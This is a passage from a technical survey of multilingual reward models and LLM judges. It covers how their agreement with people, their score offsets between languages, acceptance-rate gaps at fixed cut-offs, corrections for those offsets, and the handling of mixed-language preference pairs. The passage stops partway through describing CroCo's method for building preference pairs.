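*Pariksha* uses questions written by native speakers instead of translated ones. There are 20 for each of ten Indian languages: five about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. One Telugu question asks why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child.

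The data company Karya, which hires many people from rural and marginalised communities, supplied the annotators. Three annotators compared each pair of answers on smartphones, choosing the better one or a tie, and recorded a spoken reason for each choice. The majority choice decided the result, and the pair counted as a tie if all three chose differently. People and GPT-4 also rated single answers on language quality, how well they did the task, and whether they contained made-up information.

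The table shows Fleiss' kappa averaged over the ten languages.

| Questions | Choosing: people with people | Choosing: people with GPT-4 | Rating: people with people | Rating: people with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

When choosing between two answers, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, and at least as well in Hindi and Kannada. Its agreement was lowest in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. When rating single answers, it agreed with people much less, especially in Bengali and Odia. It also gave higher scores than people did and missed grammatical mistakes.

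GPT-4 also declared fewer ties than people did. When people judged that both answers contained made-up information, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time.

Agreement on individual pairs is a stricter test than agreement on which chatbots are best. *Pariksha* ranks the chatbots by their wins and compares the human ranking with GPT-4's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averages 0.76 and ranges from 0.66 in Bengali to 0.85 in Gujarati. In Marathi it is 0.82, even though GPT-4 and people often disagreed there about single pairs. Errors that favour no particular chatbot cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but bias towards one chatbot remains, and GPT-4 ranked itself 1.4 places higher on average than people did.

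### Newer models

None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. Even the PRIMEAPE judges mostly date from 2024 and 2025. Newer results on M-RewardBench, however, are much better.

*CroCo* (May 2026) reports accuracy for German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, and an average over all 23 languages, so readers can calculate the average for the other 17.

| Evaluator | Type | Six European languages | Remaining languages | All |
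|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | Judge | 84.6% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 90.7% | 87.3% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Judge | 91.3% | 90.6% | 90.8% |

An ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on English preference data, is now more accurate than the best judge of 2024. Its accuracy still drops by more than three points outside the six European languages, while the newer judge's drops by less than one.

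*mR3* reports that Qwen3-4B, used as a judge, scored 88.0% on the English RewardBench, 84.5% on M-RewardBench and 80.1% on MM-Eval. Qwen3-8B scored 88.8%, 86.6% and 82.0%. The gaps between English and M-RewardBench, 3.5 and 2.2 points, are about the same as for the judges of 2024, but the Qwen3 models are much smaller and have higher English scores. Some of this improvement may not be real, since the English pairs have been public since 2024 and newer models may have seen them in training.

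High accuracy on these tests also does not carry over to every kind of judgment. On MENLO's pairs, which test whether an answer sounds like a local native speaker, Whitehouse and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout was right 36.1% of the time without special training and 45.8% with it. The change was erratic across language varieties, with accuracy rising from 18.7% to 65.1% for Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters but falling from 47.7% to 23.1% for American English. Each variety has fewer than 140 pairs on average, so these figures are a weak basis for ranking languages.

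### Why ranking is weaker outside English

The main explanation is probably that many evaluators do not know the language well enough. M-RewardBench gives every evaluator the same translated pairs, yet GPT-4 Turbo scored 83.2% in Hindi while Tülu 2.5 scored 56.3%. If bad translation were the main problem, it should have hurt them all. Qwen3.6's average of 90.8% also suggests that translation made only a small share of the labels wrong.

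Translation errors still lower accuracy somewhat. Gureja and colleagues translated the test a second time with NLLB, an open translation model that generally does worse than Google Translate, and accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower on that version. A strong model can often guess what a clumsy sentence was supposed to mean, so poor translation may lower accuracy most for evaluators that already struggle with the language.

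Neither explanation accounts for the low scores in English and French in PRIMEAPE, where ties and annotators' habits matter more. High accuracy also doesn't rule out other problems, since Zhou and colleagues found it in evaluators whose absolute scores shifted considerably with the language.

Cultural content is a separate difficulty, and *Pariksha* gives the best evidence of its size. When people chose between answers, their agreement with each other was 0.07 lower on cultural questions than on health and finance questions, and GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.11 lower. Most of GPT-4's drop may therefore come from the questions being harder to agree on. For ratings of single answers, agreement between people fell by only 0.02, while GPT-4's agreement with them fell by 0.13, which suggests that GPT-4 lacks cultural knowledge. M-RewardBench could not have detected this because its questions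 come from an English test.

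## Why scores in different languages are not comparable

A reward model can rank answers equally well in English and in Hindi and still score every Hindi answer higher. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores.

### What training leaves open

Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. In most preference pairs, both answers are in the language of the prompt. Suppose a second reward model gives the same scores plus an offset b that depends only on that language:

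r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(language of x).

For any pair, the offset cancels:

r′(x, chosen) − r′(x, rejected) = [r(x, chosen) + b] − [r(x, rejected) + b] = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected).

Both models have the same loss on every pair, whatever the offset b is in each language, so training on such pairs never determines b. They also put every pair in the same order, so their pairwise accuracy is identical.

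*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that two reward functions predict the same preferences if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, as the language offset does.

Sports ratings have the same limitation. If the teams in two leagues never play each other, we can't tell from their results whether 1,500 points in one league are worth 1,500 in the other. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), ratings can be compared only if matches connect all the competitors, directly or through chains of shared opponents. When each training pair is written in a single language, no comparisons connect one language to another. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes a similar point about reward models, whose scores are comparable only between answers connected by similar training comparisons.

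A developer can fix the level by adding a term to the loss. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) uses

loss + η × (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))²,

where η is a small positive number. The extra term pulls the average of the two scores towards zero for every prompt. But this settles the offset by assumption. If the Hindi answers in the training data are worse than the English ones, their scores will centre on zero all the same.

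The derivation proves only that an offset can exist. Researchers have to score the same content in several languages to measure its size and find out which languages get higher scores because of it.

### The same answers in 23 languages

Zhou and colleagues did this with the English RewardBench and its translation, M-RewardBench. They tested four reward models and four LLM judges on 400 answers per language, 100 from each of the benchmark's four categories. The judges graded answers from 1 to 5, following instructions written in the answer's language. To compare scores between languages, the researchers used only the rejected answer from each pair, because the scores of rejected answers are more spread out.

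Reward models use different scales, so the researchers standardised each model's scores to an average of 0 before combining them. The table shows the averages for selected languages.

| Language | Four judges (1 to 5) | Four reward models (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Persian | 3.50 | 0.17 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 0.22 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
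| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

Languages with less text online tend to score higher. For the reward models, the Spearman correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score is −0.81, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exact opposites. The pattern is weaker for the judges, and it has exceptions. For example, Indonesian has far less text online than English, but its reward scores are nearly as low.

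All eight evaluators scored some languages higher than others by more than chance would explain. Across the 16 combinations of reward model and category, language alone explains between 0.7% and 16.5% of the variation in scores, with an average of 4%. The effect is largest for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Broadly the same languages score highest and lowest across evaluators, but the exact pattern of scores is almost uncorrelated between some pairs, so a correction for one reward model may not work for another.

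The Bradley-Terry derivation does not cover every evaluator in the study. The LLM judges grade answers directly, so their shift must have another source. One of the reward models, URM, also differs because it scores several attributes of an answer and then combines them with a layer trained on preference data, according to *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024). Ratings of single answers set the level of the scores, but only in the languages of the answers that people rated.

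#### Newer judges

Zhou and colleagues also tested two judges they call "frontier" models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages was 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.71 to 1.28 points for Qwen3-32B. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current judges.

Somewhat newer judges still score differently by language. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade software that AI agents had written for 55 tasks. The models graded from 0 to 100 and received their instructions in eight languages. On average, GPT-4o's grades were 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. The shifts in this study depended on the judge as well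 as the language, and they did not follow a simple rule about low-resource languages.

### One threshold, different acceptance rates

An offset matters when a system compares scores with a fixed cut-off. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off for each reward model and category at the median score over all languages, so about half of the answers passed. They then compared the share that passed in the most and least favoured languages.

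| Category | Gap in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 |
| Difficult chat | 43.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 |
| Safety | 36.9 |

These figures appear to be averages over the four reward models, since one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, has a gap of 44 points. On safety questions, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

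One of the safety prompts asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The chosen answer challenges the premise, and the rejected one accepts it. The Skywork model ranked them correctly in both languages, but it gave the rejected answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A filter with any cut-off between those scores, such as 0, would block the English version and let the Ukrainian one through.

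Zhou and colleagues do not state the cut-off in this example, but it must be stricter than the median they use elsewhere, because both versions of the answer scored far above the median. The same model's median safety score was −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. These medians are 8.61 points apart, so the 8.08-point difference between the two versions' scores is not unusual.

The study's summary overstates pairwise accuracy as above 90%. In the full results, the eight evaluators average between 80.0% and 90.9% on chat and safety, and URM was right on only 56% of ordinary chat pairs in Hebrew. The main finding does not depend on the higher figure, because acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points even among languages where accuracy exceeded 95%.

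Some of the safety prompts only sound dangerous, and the rejected answer to those can be a needless refusal. An accepted answer to a safety prompt is therefore not always harmful content that got past a filter.

### A higher score or a narrower scale?

Evaluators may score all answers higher in some languages, or they may use a narrower range of scores there, rating bad answers too high and good answers too low. Either would raise the average score of rejected answers. Because the averages cover only those answers, they cannot distinguish the two explanations on their own.

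Son and colleagues found that evaluators' scores covered a narrower range in languages with less text, because good answers scored lower and bad answers scored higher. They used a part of MM-Eval covering 122 languages, in which the good answers are reading tests that people translated and the bad answers mix passages, questions and choices from different tests. One of the evaluators was the Skywork model that Zhou and colleagues used.

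Another evaluator, Prometheus 2, gave a good test 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where it wrote that the question had nothing to do with the passage. It gave a scrambled test 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, where it wrote that the passage supported the question well.

Son and colleagues measure the narrowing with an index:

index = average over languages of (score gap between good and bad answers in that language / largest gap in any language).

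An evaluator with the same gap in every language would score 1. The commercial judges scored about 0.8 or more, while the open judges and reward models rarely scored above 0.6. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports a similar result for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. Native speakers' average scores ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while LLM judges' averages ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89.

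A narrower score range would lower the scores of good answers and raise those of rejected ones, which would help explain why studies disagree about the direction of the bias. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers in which judges gave lower scores in low-resource languages. One of them, by Fu and Liu, used only correct reference answers, so a narrower range could help account for its lower scores.

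The category averages from the 23-language study allow a rough check of whether scores span a narrower range in Hindi than in English. If they do, the categories with the lowest English scores should rise most in Hindi.

| Category | Judges: English | Judges: Hindi | Rise | Reward models: English | Reward models: Hindi | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.72 | 4.14 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
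| Reasoning | 3.37 | 3.70 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Difficult chat | 3.33 | 4.08 | 0.75 | −0.82 | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Safety | 2.59 | 2.91 | 0.32 | −2.15 | −1.02 | 1.13 |

The reward models fit this pattern, with much larger rises in difficult chat and safety. The judges do not, because their Hindi scores rise more in chat than in safety. The reward models' scores are probably both higher overall and in a narrower range in Hindi, while the judges' scores are mainly higher overall. Also comparing the average scores of the chosen answers across the 23 languages would be a much better test.

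### Why would an unfamiliar language score higher?

Zhou and colleagues suspect that evaluators are more lenient when they are less certain. An evaluator would then apply a less strict standard of good text in an unfamiliar language, and give the same answer a higher score than it would in a familiar one.

To measure uncertainty, they took the language model underlying each reward model and calculated how improbable it found each token of an answer:

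total surprise = −Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens).

The researchers added up the surprise values of the tokens instead of averaging them, because tokenisers split unfamiliar languages into more pieces. Suppose an answer takes 100 tokens in English and 200 in another language, with a surprise of 3 per token in both. Judged by the average, the two languages would look equally easy for the model. But the totals are 300 and 600, and since the content is the same, the researchers attribute the difference to the language.

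Languages with more total surprise tended to have higher scores when the scores were averaged over all four reward models, with a Spearman correlation of +0.81. For individual models, the correlation ranged from +0.35 to +0.67, and the lowest, for URM, could be due to chance.

#### Surprise or length?

Total surprise also rises with length, and reward models often prefer long answers. A language with a high tokenisation premium could therefore score higher only because its answers take more tokens. Dividing total surprise by surprise per token gives the approximate number of tokens per answer. The table shows this number for URM's underlying model, along with the average scores of the two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, which share a tokeniser.

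| Language | Total surprise | Surprise per token | Tokens per answer (approx.) | URM score | Skywork score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,603 | 33.52 | 107 | −0.30 | −1.24 |
| Italian | 4,873 | 32.45 | 150 | −0.32 | 0.12 |
| Arabic | 4,853 | 31.55 | 154 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.45 | 210 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 33.97 | 278 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

Surprise per token is about 33 in every language, so total surprise is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. That value is implausibly high, because a model that guessed at random from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would average only 11.8. The calculation may be wrong, in which case total surprise for these models measures little besides length.

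The study's regressions don't include the number of tokens, so length remains a possible explanation, but the table is evidence that it isn't the only one. Italian and Arabic answers have almost the same number of tokens, yet both reward models score the Arabic ones higher. Hebrew answers have almost twice as many tokens as Arabic ones but get a slightly lower score from Skywork.

Zhou and colleagues also tried measures of uncertainty that do not use token probabilities. For two of the judges, they sampled five written judgments of each answer and measured how much the judgments differed in meaning. Languages whose judgments differed more received higher scores, with correlations of +0.65 and +0.68, but for individual answers the correlations were only +0.19 and +0.24. For URM, they measured the spread of its five attribute scores, which had a suspiciously high correlation of +0.92 with the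 final score of individual answers. If the attributes include wordiness or complexity as well as correctness, a good answer should have uneven attribute scores even when the model is certain.

#### What the regressions show

The researchers predicted scores from total surprise alone, from language alone, and from both. In 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and category, using both explained 1.5 to 19.1 percentage points more of the variation in scores than surprise alone. The exception was URM on safety. Language therefore has an effect on scores that surprise, at least as measured here, does not capture.

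They also checked whether more surprising answers score higher within a single language, which we would expect if uncertainty raises scores. The table shows how many of the 23 languages had a clearly positive relationship and how many had a clearly negative one.

| Reward model | Chat | Difficult chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 3 positive, 0 negative | 23 positive, 0 negative | 23 positive, 0 negative | 2 positive, 1 negative |
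| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | 1 positive, 0 negative | 0 positive, 3 negative | 23 positive, 0 negative | 2 positive, 0 negative |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 0 positive, 7 negative | 0 positive, 16 negative | 19 positive, 0 negative | 16 positive, 0 negative |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 0 positive, 16 negative | 0 positive, 23 negative | 8 positive, 0 negative | 23 positive, 0 negative |

The direction is not consistent, which is evidence against uncertainty as the whole explanation. If total surprise mostly measures length, the table is also evidence against length bias. The Llama-based Skywork model has its largest language effect in difficult chat, where longer answers in the same language tend to score lower. In reasoning, where longer answers usually score higher, the gap in acceptance between languages is smallest. This comparison is imperfect because a longer answer within one language usually has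 different content, while a translation can take more tokens to say the same thing. Adding token counts to the regressions would be a simple next step.

#### The effect of translation

Translation is another possible cause. M-RewardBench is a machine translation that people checked, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as professionally translated by people. Only the English answers are originals. Zhang and colleagues found that LLM judges favour machine-translated text, especially in low-resource languages, which would produce the same pattern of scores. Translation can also fix clumsy wording that made an answer worse, and this could raise the averages because they cover only the worse answers. Scoring answers that native speakers had translated by hand would show how much of the offset remains without machine translation.

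### Which uses are affected

An offset matters when a system compares scores across languages. It cancels when every comparison is between answers to one prompt in one language.

| Use | Affected by a language offset? |
|---|---|
| Accepting answers above one cut-off in several languages | Yes |
| Comparing a chatbot's average score in Hindi with its average in English | Yes |
| Keeping the highest-scoring answers from a multilingual collection as training data | Yes |
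| Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt, all in one language | No |
| Comparing two chatbots on the same prompts in one language | No |
| Training that compares answers to the same prompt, all in one language | No |

Filters often apply one cut-off to all languages. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of Perspective API, Google's tool for detecting toxic comments, which found that the tool would have moderated about four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. Perspective is not a reward model, but a single cut-off causes the same problem with reward scores.

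In training, REINFORCE Leave One Out compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. If three answers get rewards of 1, 2 and 6, the third is 4.5 above the average of the other two. Adding 5 to every reward gives 6, 7 and 11, and the difference is still 4.5.

The result of training should not change with other algorithms either. With the usual KL penalty, the best possible chatbot gives each answer a probability proportional to

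original probability × e^(reward / β).

An offset b multiplies this by e^(b / β) for every answer to the prompt, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves this for any offset that depends only on the prompt. In practice, the offset can still affect how training reaches that result, because training that subtracts no baseline from the rewards can be unstable, and a large offset adds to the noise.

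A narrower range of scores does not cancel in the same way. If the score differences between Hindi answers are 20% smaller than they should be, the KL penalty is larger relative to them, and the chatbot learns less from the Hindi prompts. Some algorithms avoid this by also dividing each prompt's rewards by their spread.

Combining reward models can cause problems even in one language. Developers sometimes take the lowest score from a group of reward models as a cautious estimate. But if one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', its score will always be the lowest and the other models will have no influence. *Helping or Herding?* introduced its extra loss term to prevent this.

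All of this assumes that the chatbot answers a given prompt in only one language. If its answers can be in different languages, the offset no longer cancels, and training can reward the chatbot for switching languages.

### Correcting scores for each language

The simplest correction is to estimate the offset and subtract it. With the same content in every language, the estimate is

offset for a language = average score in that language − average score over all languages.

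Subtracting each language's offset from its scores and using one cut-off for all languages has the same effect as keeping the original scores and adding the offset to that language's cut-off. Zhou and colleagues applied this correction to each reward model and category.

| Category | Acceptance gap before (points) | After (points) | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 | 55.2% |
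| Difficult chat | 43.0 | 13.0 | 66.9% |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 | 56.9% |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 | 64.8% |
| All | 33.4 | 11.6 | 60.9% |

The correction is worth making, but its benefit will probably be smaller on new answers, because the researchers tested the offsets on the same answers they used to estimate them. They also report that the correction removed 100% of the variation between the languages' average scores. This result was guaranteed, because subtracting each language's deviation from the overall average makes the averages equal.

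Part of the remaining gap of 11.6 points probably comes from the small sample. With 100 answers per language in each category, the highest and lowest of 23 acceptance rates would differ by several points even after a perfect correction. But some of the gap is real, because the spread of scores differs between languages. After correction, the standard deviation is 5.92 in English and about 4.7 in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, so one cut-off still accepts different shares of answers unless it falls near the middle. In addition, 18.8% of the variation in corrected scores comes from particular answers that score higher or lower in particular languages, which no single offset can fix.

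#### Adjusting the whole range

A correction based on ranks can deal with differences in spread. The training method from Guo and colleagues scores an answer by how similar it is to a reference answer, which may be in another language. To correct these scores, they collected similarity scores for matching and non-matching texts in each pair of languages. One version of the correction subtracts a constant for each language pair. The other replaces a score with the fraction of the collected scores that are lower, so a score higher than 80% of them becomes 0.8, whatever the original scale.

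Developers who filter web text already set separate cut-offs for each language. *FineWeb2* (2025), a large multilingual collection, bases the cut-offs for its quality rules on each language's own text, which improved the models trained on it in every language tested. These rules measure properties such as repetition, not reward, but the problem is similar. A cut-off also has to suit the evaluator. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), three language models ranked web documents in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, but kept different amounts of text under the same cut-off.

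Accepting the same share of answers in every language is safe only if the answers are equally good across languages. If a chatbot writes worse Hindi than English, a filter that passes the top half in each language will let through Hindi answers that it should have blocked. The 23-language study avoids this problem by using the same content in every language. A developer with ordinary user conversations needs translated answers or human ratings to separate the offset in scores between languages from a real difference in quality.

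#### When every evaluator has the same shift

Using several judges is not a substitute for human ratings. The correction from Mahmood and colleagues needs no human labels. It calculates how far each judge's average in a language departs from what the judge's overall average and the language's overall average would predict:

adjustment = average for this judge in this language − judge's average − language's average + overall average.

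It then subtracts the adjustment from the judge's scores in that language. Suppose judge A averages 60 in English and 80 in Hindi, and judge B averages 60 in English and 70 in Hindi.

| Judge | English before | Hindi before | English after | Hindi after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | 62.5 | 77.5 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 57.5 | 72.5 |

After the correction, judge A scores 5 points above judge B in both languages, but both still score Hindi 15 points higher than English. The method cannot show whether the Hindi answers are better or the judges share a bias. Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators tend to favour some of the same languages. Mahmood and colleagues note that removing a shared shift requires an outside reference, such as human labels.

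Correcting scores for each language also depends on identifying the language correctly, which can fail when a text mixes languages. Adjusting a reward model's scores after training may therefore be less reliable than training it on data that connects the languages.

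## Comparing answers written in different languages

A mixed-language pair is a preference pair whose answers are in different languages, so the evaluator has to decide how much language matters as well as which answer is better.

Most mixed-language pairs are unplanned, as when one chatbot answers a Korean question in Korean and another switches to English. Training can make such switches more common. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models trained on tasks with checkable answers may start to reason in English even when the prompt is in another language.

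*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) describes users who write requests in Chinese but keep software names and technical terms in English. A reply in either language might suit them. Some developers also combine answers in different languages on purpose, as in *CroCo*.

### HelpSteer3's rule for the wrong language

Wang and colleagues told the multilingual annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference to penalise answers in the wrong language, normally any language other than the prompt's. The penalty depends on how much the change of language affects the user, whom the guidelines assume to be fluent in English. An English answer to a Chinese prompt therefore loses 2 points for clarity, while a Japanese answer loses 4. This lowers the overall helpfulness rating, which determines the preference.

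On the 1-to-5 scale, a 4-point deduction lowers even a perfect answer to a 1. The table shows what happens to an answer that would otherwise deserve a 5 if its helpfulness falls by the full deduction.

| Language of the answer | Helpfulness | Against a Chinese answer rated 4 | Against a Chinese answer rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5 | Wins by 1 | Wins by 3 |
| English | 3 | Loses by 1 | Wins by 1 |
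| Japanese | 1 | Loses by 3 | Loses by 1 |

A reward model trained on such labels learns to score English as an acceptable second choice. A chatbot tuned with it could earn a higher reward by switching to English whenever its English answer is more than two points better than its answer in the user's language, which is most likely for the languages it writes worst.

That suits a user who reads English well, but to someone who reads no English, the English answer is as useless as the Japanese one. Assuming that users read English may have been fair for the people who volunteered their ChatGPT conversations in early 2023, many of whom probably did, but it fits later and broader groups of users less well.

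The rule can also be too harsh on answers in a closely related language. The guidelines' description of the lowest clarity rating mentions a Spanish answer to a Portuguese prompt. Many Portuguese speakers can follow written Spanish, and some read it more easily than English.

If a prompt contains two or more languages and does not request one of them, an answer in any of those languages is exempt from the deduction. This makes sense for people who regularly mix languages, but it works less well when someone asks a question in Chinese and pastes in a long English error message. An annotator who counts the pasted text as a second language would accept an English reply, even though the user probably wanted a Chinese one.

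### Who can label a mixed-language pair?

To compare the content of two answers in different languages, an annotator must read both languages. HelpSteer3's multilingual annotators skipped tasks that required much reading or writing in a language other than English or the one they were hired for. An annotator hired for Chinese could therefore be expected to compare a Chinese answer with an English one, but not with a Japanese one. The 4-point deduction makes that comparison unnecessary because the Japanese answer ends up with the lowest rating regardless of its content, so the label contains no information about it.

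Bilingual annotators are likely to underestimate how badly an English answer to a Chinese prompt serves someone who reads only Chinese, because they could have used the answer themselves. One solution would be to have bilingual people compare the content of the answers and to ask ordinary users separately how much an answer in the wrong language would help them.

Another approach is to translate one answer and compare the two in the same language. *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving* (2024) compared Russian answers with English answers translated into Russian to keep a judge's language bias out of the comparison. However, translation may improve or worsen the answer, and the label no longer records whether the user could have read the original.

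### How an offset reverses a comparison

A language offset, where a reward model scores answers in one language higher than equally good answers in another, cancels when both answers are in the same language but not when they are in different ones. Suppose a model scores every Hindi answer 1.5 points higher than an equally good English one, and two answers would score 3 and 2 if both were in English. If both are in Hindi, they score 4.5 and 3.5, so the better answer still leads by 1 point. But if only the weaker answer is in Hindi, it scores 3.5 against 3 and ranks above the better one.

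| Better answer | Worse answer | Scores | Difference | Probability that the better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 3.0 and 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Hindi | Hindi | 4.5 and 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Hindi | English | 4.5 and 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| English | Hindi | 3.0 and 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the reward model ranks the worse answer first. This happens whenever the offset in favour of the worse answer's language is larger than the difference in quality.

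Training can amplify the effect of the same offset. Suppose a chatbot initially replies to 1 in 100 English prompts in Hindi, its Hindi and English answers are equally good, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.5. The optimal chatbot under this reward and penalty multiplies the odds of a Hindi reply by e^(1.5 / 0.5), or about 20, so it replies in Hindi to about 17% of English prompts. Zhou, Resck and colleagues warn of such language switching but did not train a chatbot to test for it.

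The offsets were measured with both the prompt and the answer translated, so they can't simply be applied to pairs of answers in different languages. A Ukrainian answer may score well when the prompt is in Ukrainian but badly when the prompt is in English.

Mixed-language pairs can also help correct an offset between languages, because the offset no longer cancels in the loss and training can change its size. The result depends on the labels and on the variety of prompts. If every prompt is Chinese and the wrong-language answers are all in English, a reward model may learn to score Chinese answers above English ones instead of learning to score answers higher when they match the prompt's language. Adding English prompts with some Chinese answers would distinguish these two patterns.

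### Which language do LLM judges favour?

Yin tested four judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in English and one in Chinese, so the ideal verdict was always a tie. The English answers came from LLMBar, a set of 419 English instructions, each with two answers, one of which follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 mini translated the better answer into Chinese, and each judge compared the translation with the original in both orders, giving 838 verdicts per judge. The prompt included an instruction not to favour a language.

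| Judge | Tie | Chinese preferred | English preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3% | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.6% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Most verdicts were ties, and the rest favoured Chinese overall. The preference was clear for Claude Haiku and GPT-4.1 Mini. For Gemini and DeepSeek, Chinese led by only about ten verdicts out of 838, which could be chance. Translation may have contributed to the preference, since other studies have found that judges favour machine-translated text. GPT-4.1 Mini was also judging its own translations.

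In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues found the opposite for most judges when one answer was right and the other wrong. They used exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages, keeping 11,478 questions per language. Seven judges had to choose between a correct and an incorrect option, one in English and the other in another language. Ties were not allowed, and the prompt again contained an instruction to ignore language. The researchers calculated

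preference for English = accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct.

A judge that is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70% of the time when it is in Swahili has a 20-point preference for English. A judge that always picks the English answer scores 100, and an unbiased judge scores 0.

When the question was in English, most judges favoured English answers. When it was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B still favoured English almost throughout, M-Prometheus 14B almost always favoured the other language, and Prometheus 2's preference varied by language. Zhou, Luo and colleagues plot these preferences but do not list the values. For most judges, the language of the answers mattered more than the language of the question.

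The researchers also tested whether judges simply choose the text they find more predictable. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between how surprising an answer was and how strongly the judge preferred it was modest, at about −0.3 to −0.4. But language still affected the choice after they accounted for predictability, especially for Yoruba.

#### Higher scores, fewer wins

A preference for English seems to contradict the finding that evaluators give higher scores in languages with less text online. Both studies used Aya Expanse 32B as an evaluator. When Zhou, Resck and colleagues had it grade answers one at a time, it gave an average score of 4.32 out of 5 in Hindi and 3.84 in English. In direct comparisons, however, it tended to choose English answers.

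The type of task therefore seems to matter. A judge may score a Hindi answer leniently when grading it alone but favour an English answer when comparing the two, possibly because it processes English better. The answers also differed, since one study used chatbot replies that had lost a comparison and the other used short exam options. Aya Expanse favoured English answers even when the question was in the other language, so a language mismatch with the question cannot explain its preference.

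Developers therefore can't use an offset measured by grading answers one at a time to correct direct comparisons. For Aya Expanse, lowering Hindi grades to match English ones could worsen a disadvantage Hindi answers already have in mixed-language pairs. Both studies of direct comparisons tested LLM judges, so they provide only indirect evidence about ordinary reward models.

#### Text that mixes languages

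Yin also presented the instruction and both answers in English, in Chinese and in a mix of the two. The table shows accuracy, counting a tie as half right, and how often swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict.

| Judge | Accuracy: English | Accuracy: Chinese | Accuracy: blend | Order changes verdict: English | Order changes verdict: blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 13.6% | 18.4% |
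| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 9.3% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 10.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 15.0% | 19.1% |

The blend was about as hard to judge as pure Chinese, but it made the judges more sensitive to the order of the answers. Switching the language from English changed 10.7% to 14.4% of verdicts. Even in English, swapping the order changed 12.1% of verdicts on average, so some of the instability has little to do with language. A model wrote the Chinese and blended versions, but excluding 19 suspicious items only lowered the range to 9.1%–13.8%.

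### CroCo: training on a model's own answers

*CroCo* describes a way to create preference pairs without human labels in each language. The researchers translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. A chatbot wrote 64 answers to each prompt in each of the seven languages, including English, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them.

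The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. The rejected answer was the one whose score came closest to

average score − 2 × standard deviation.

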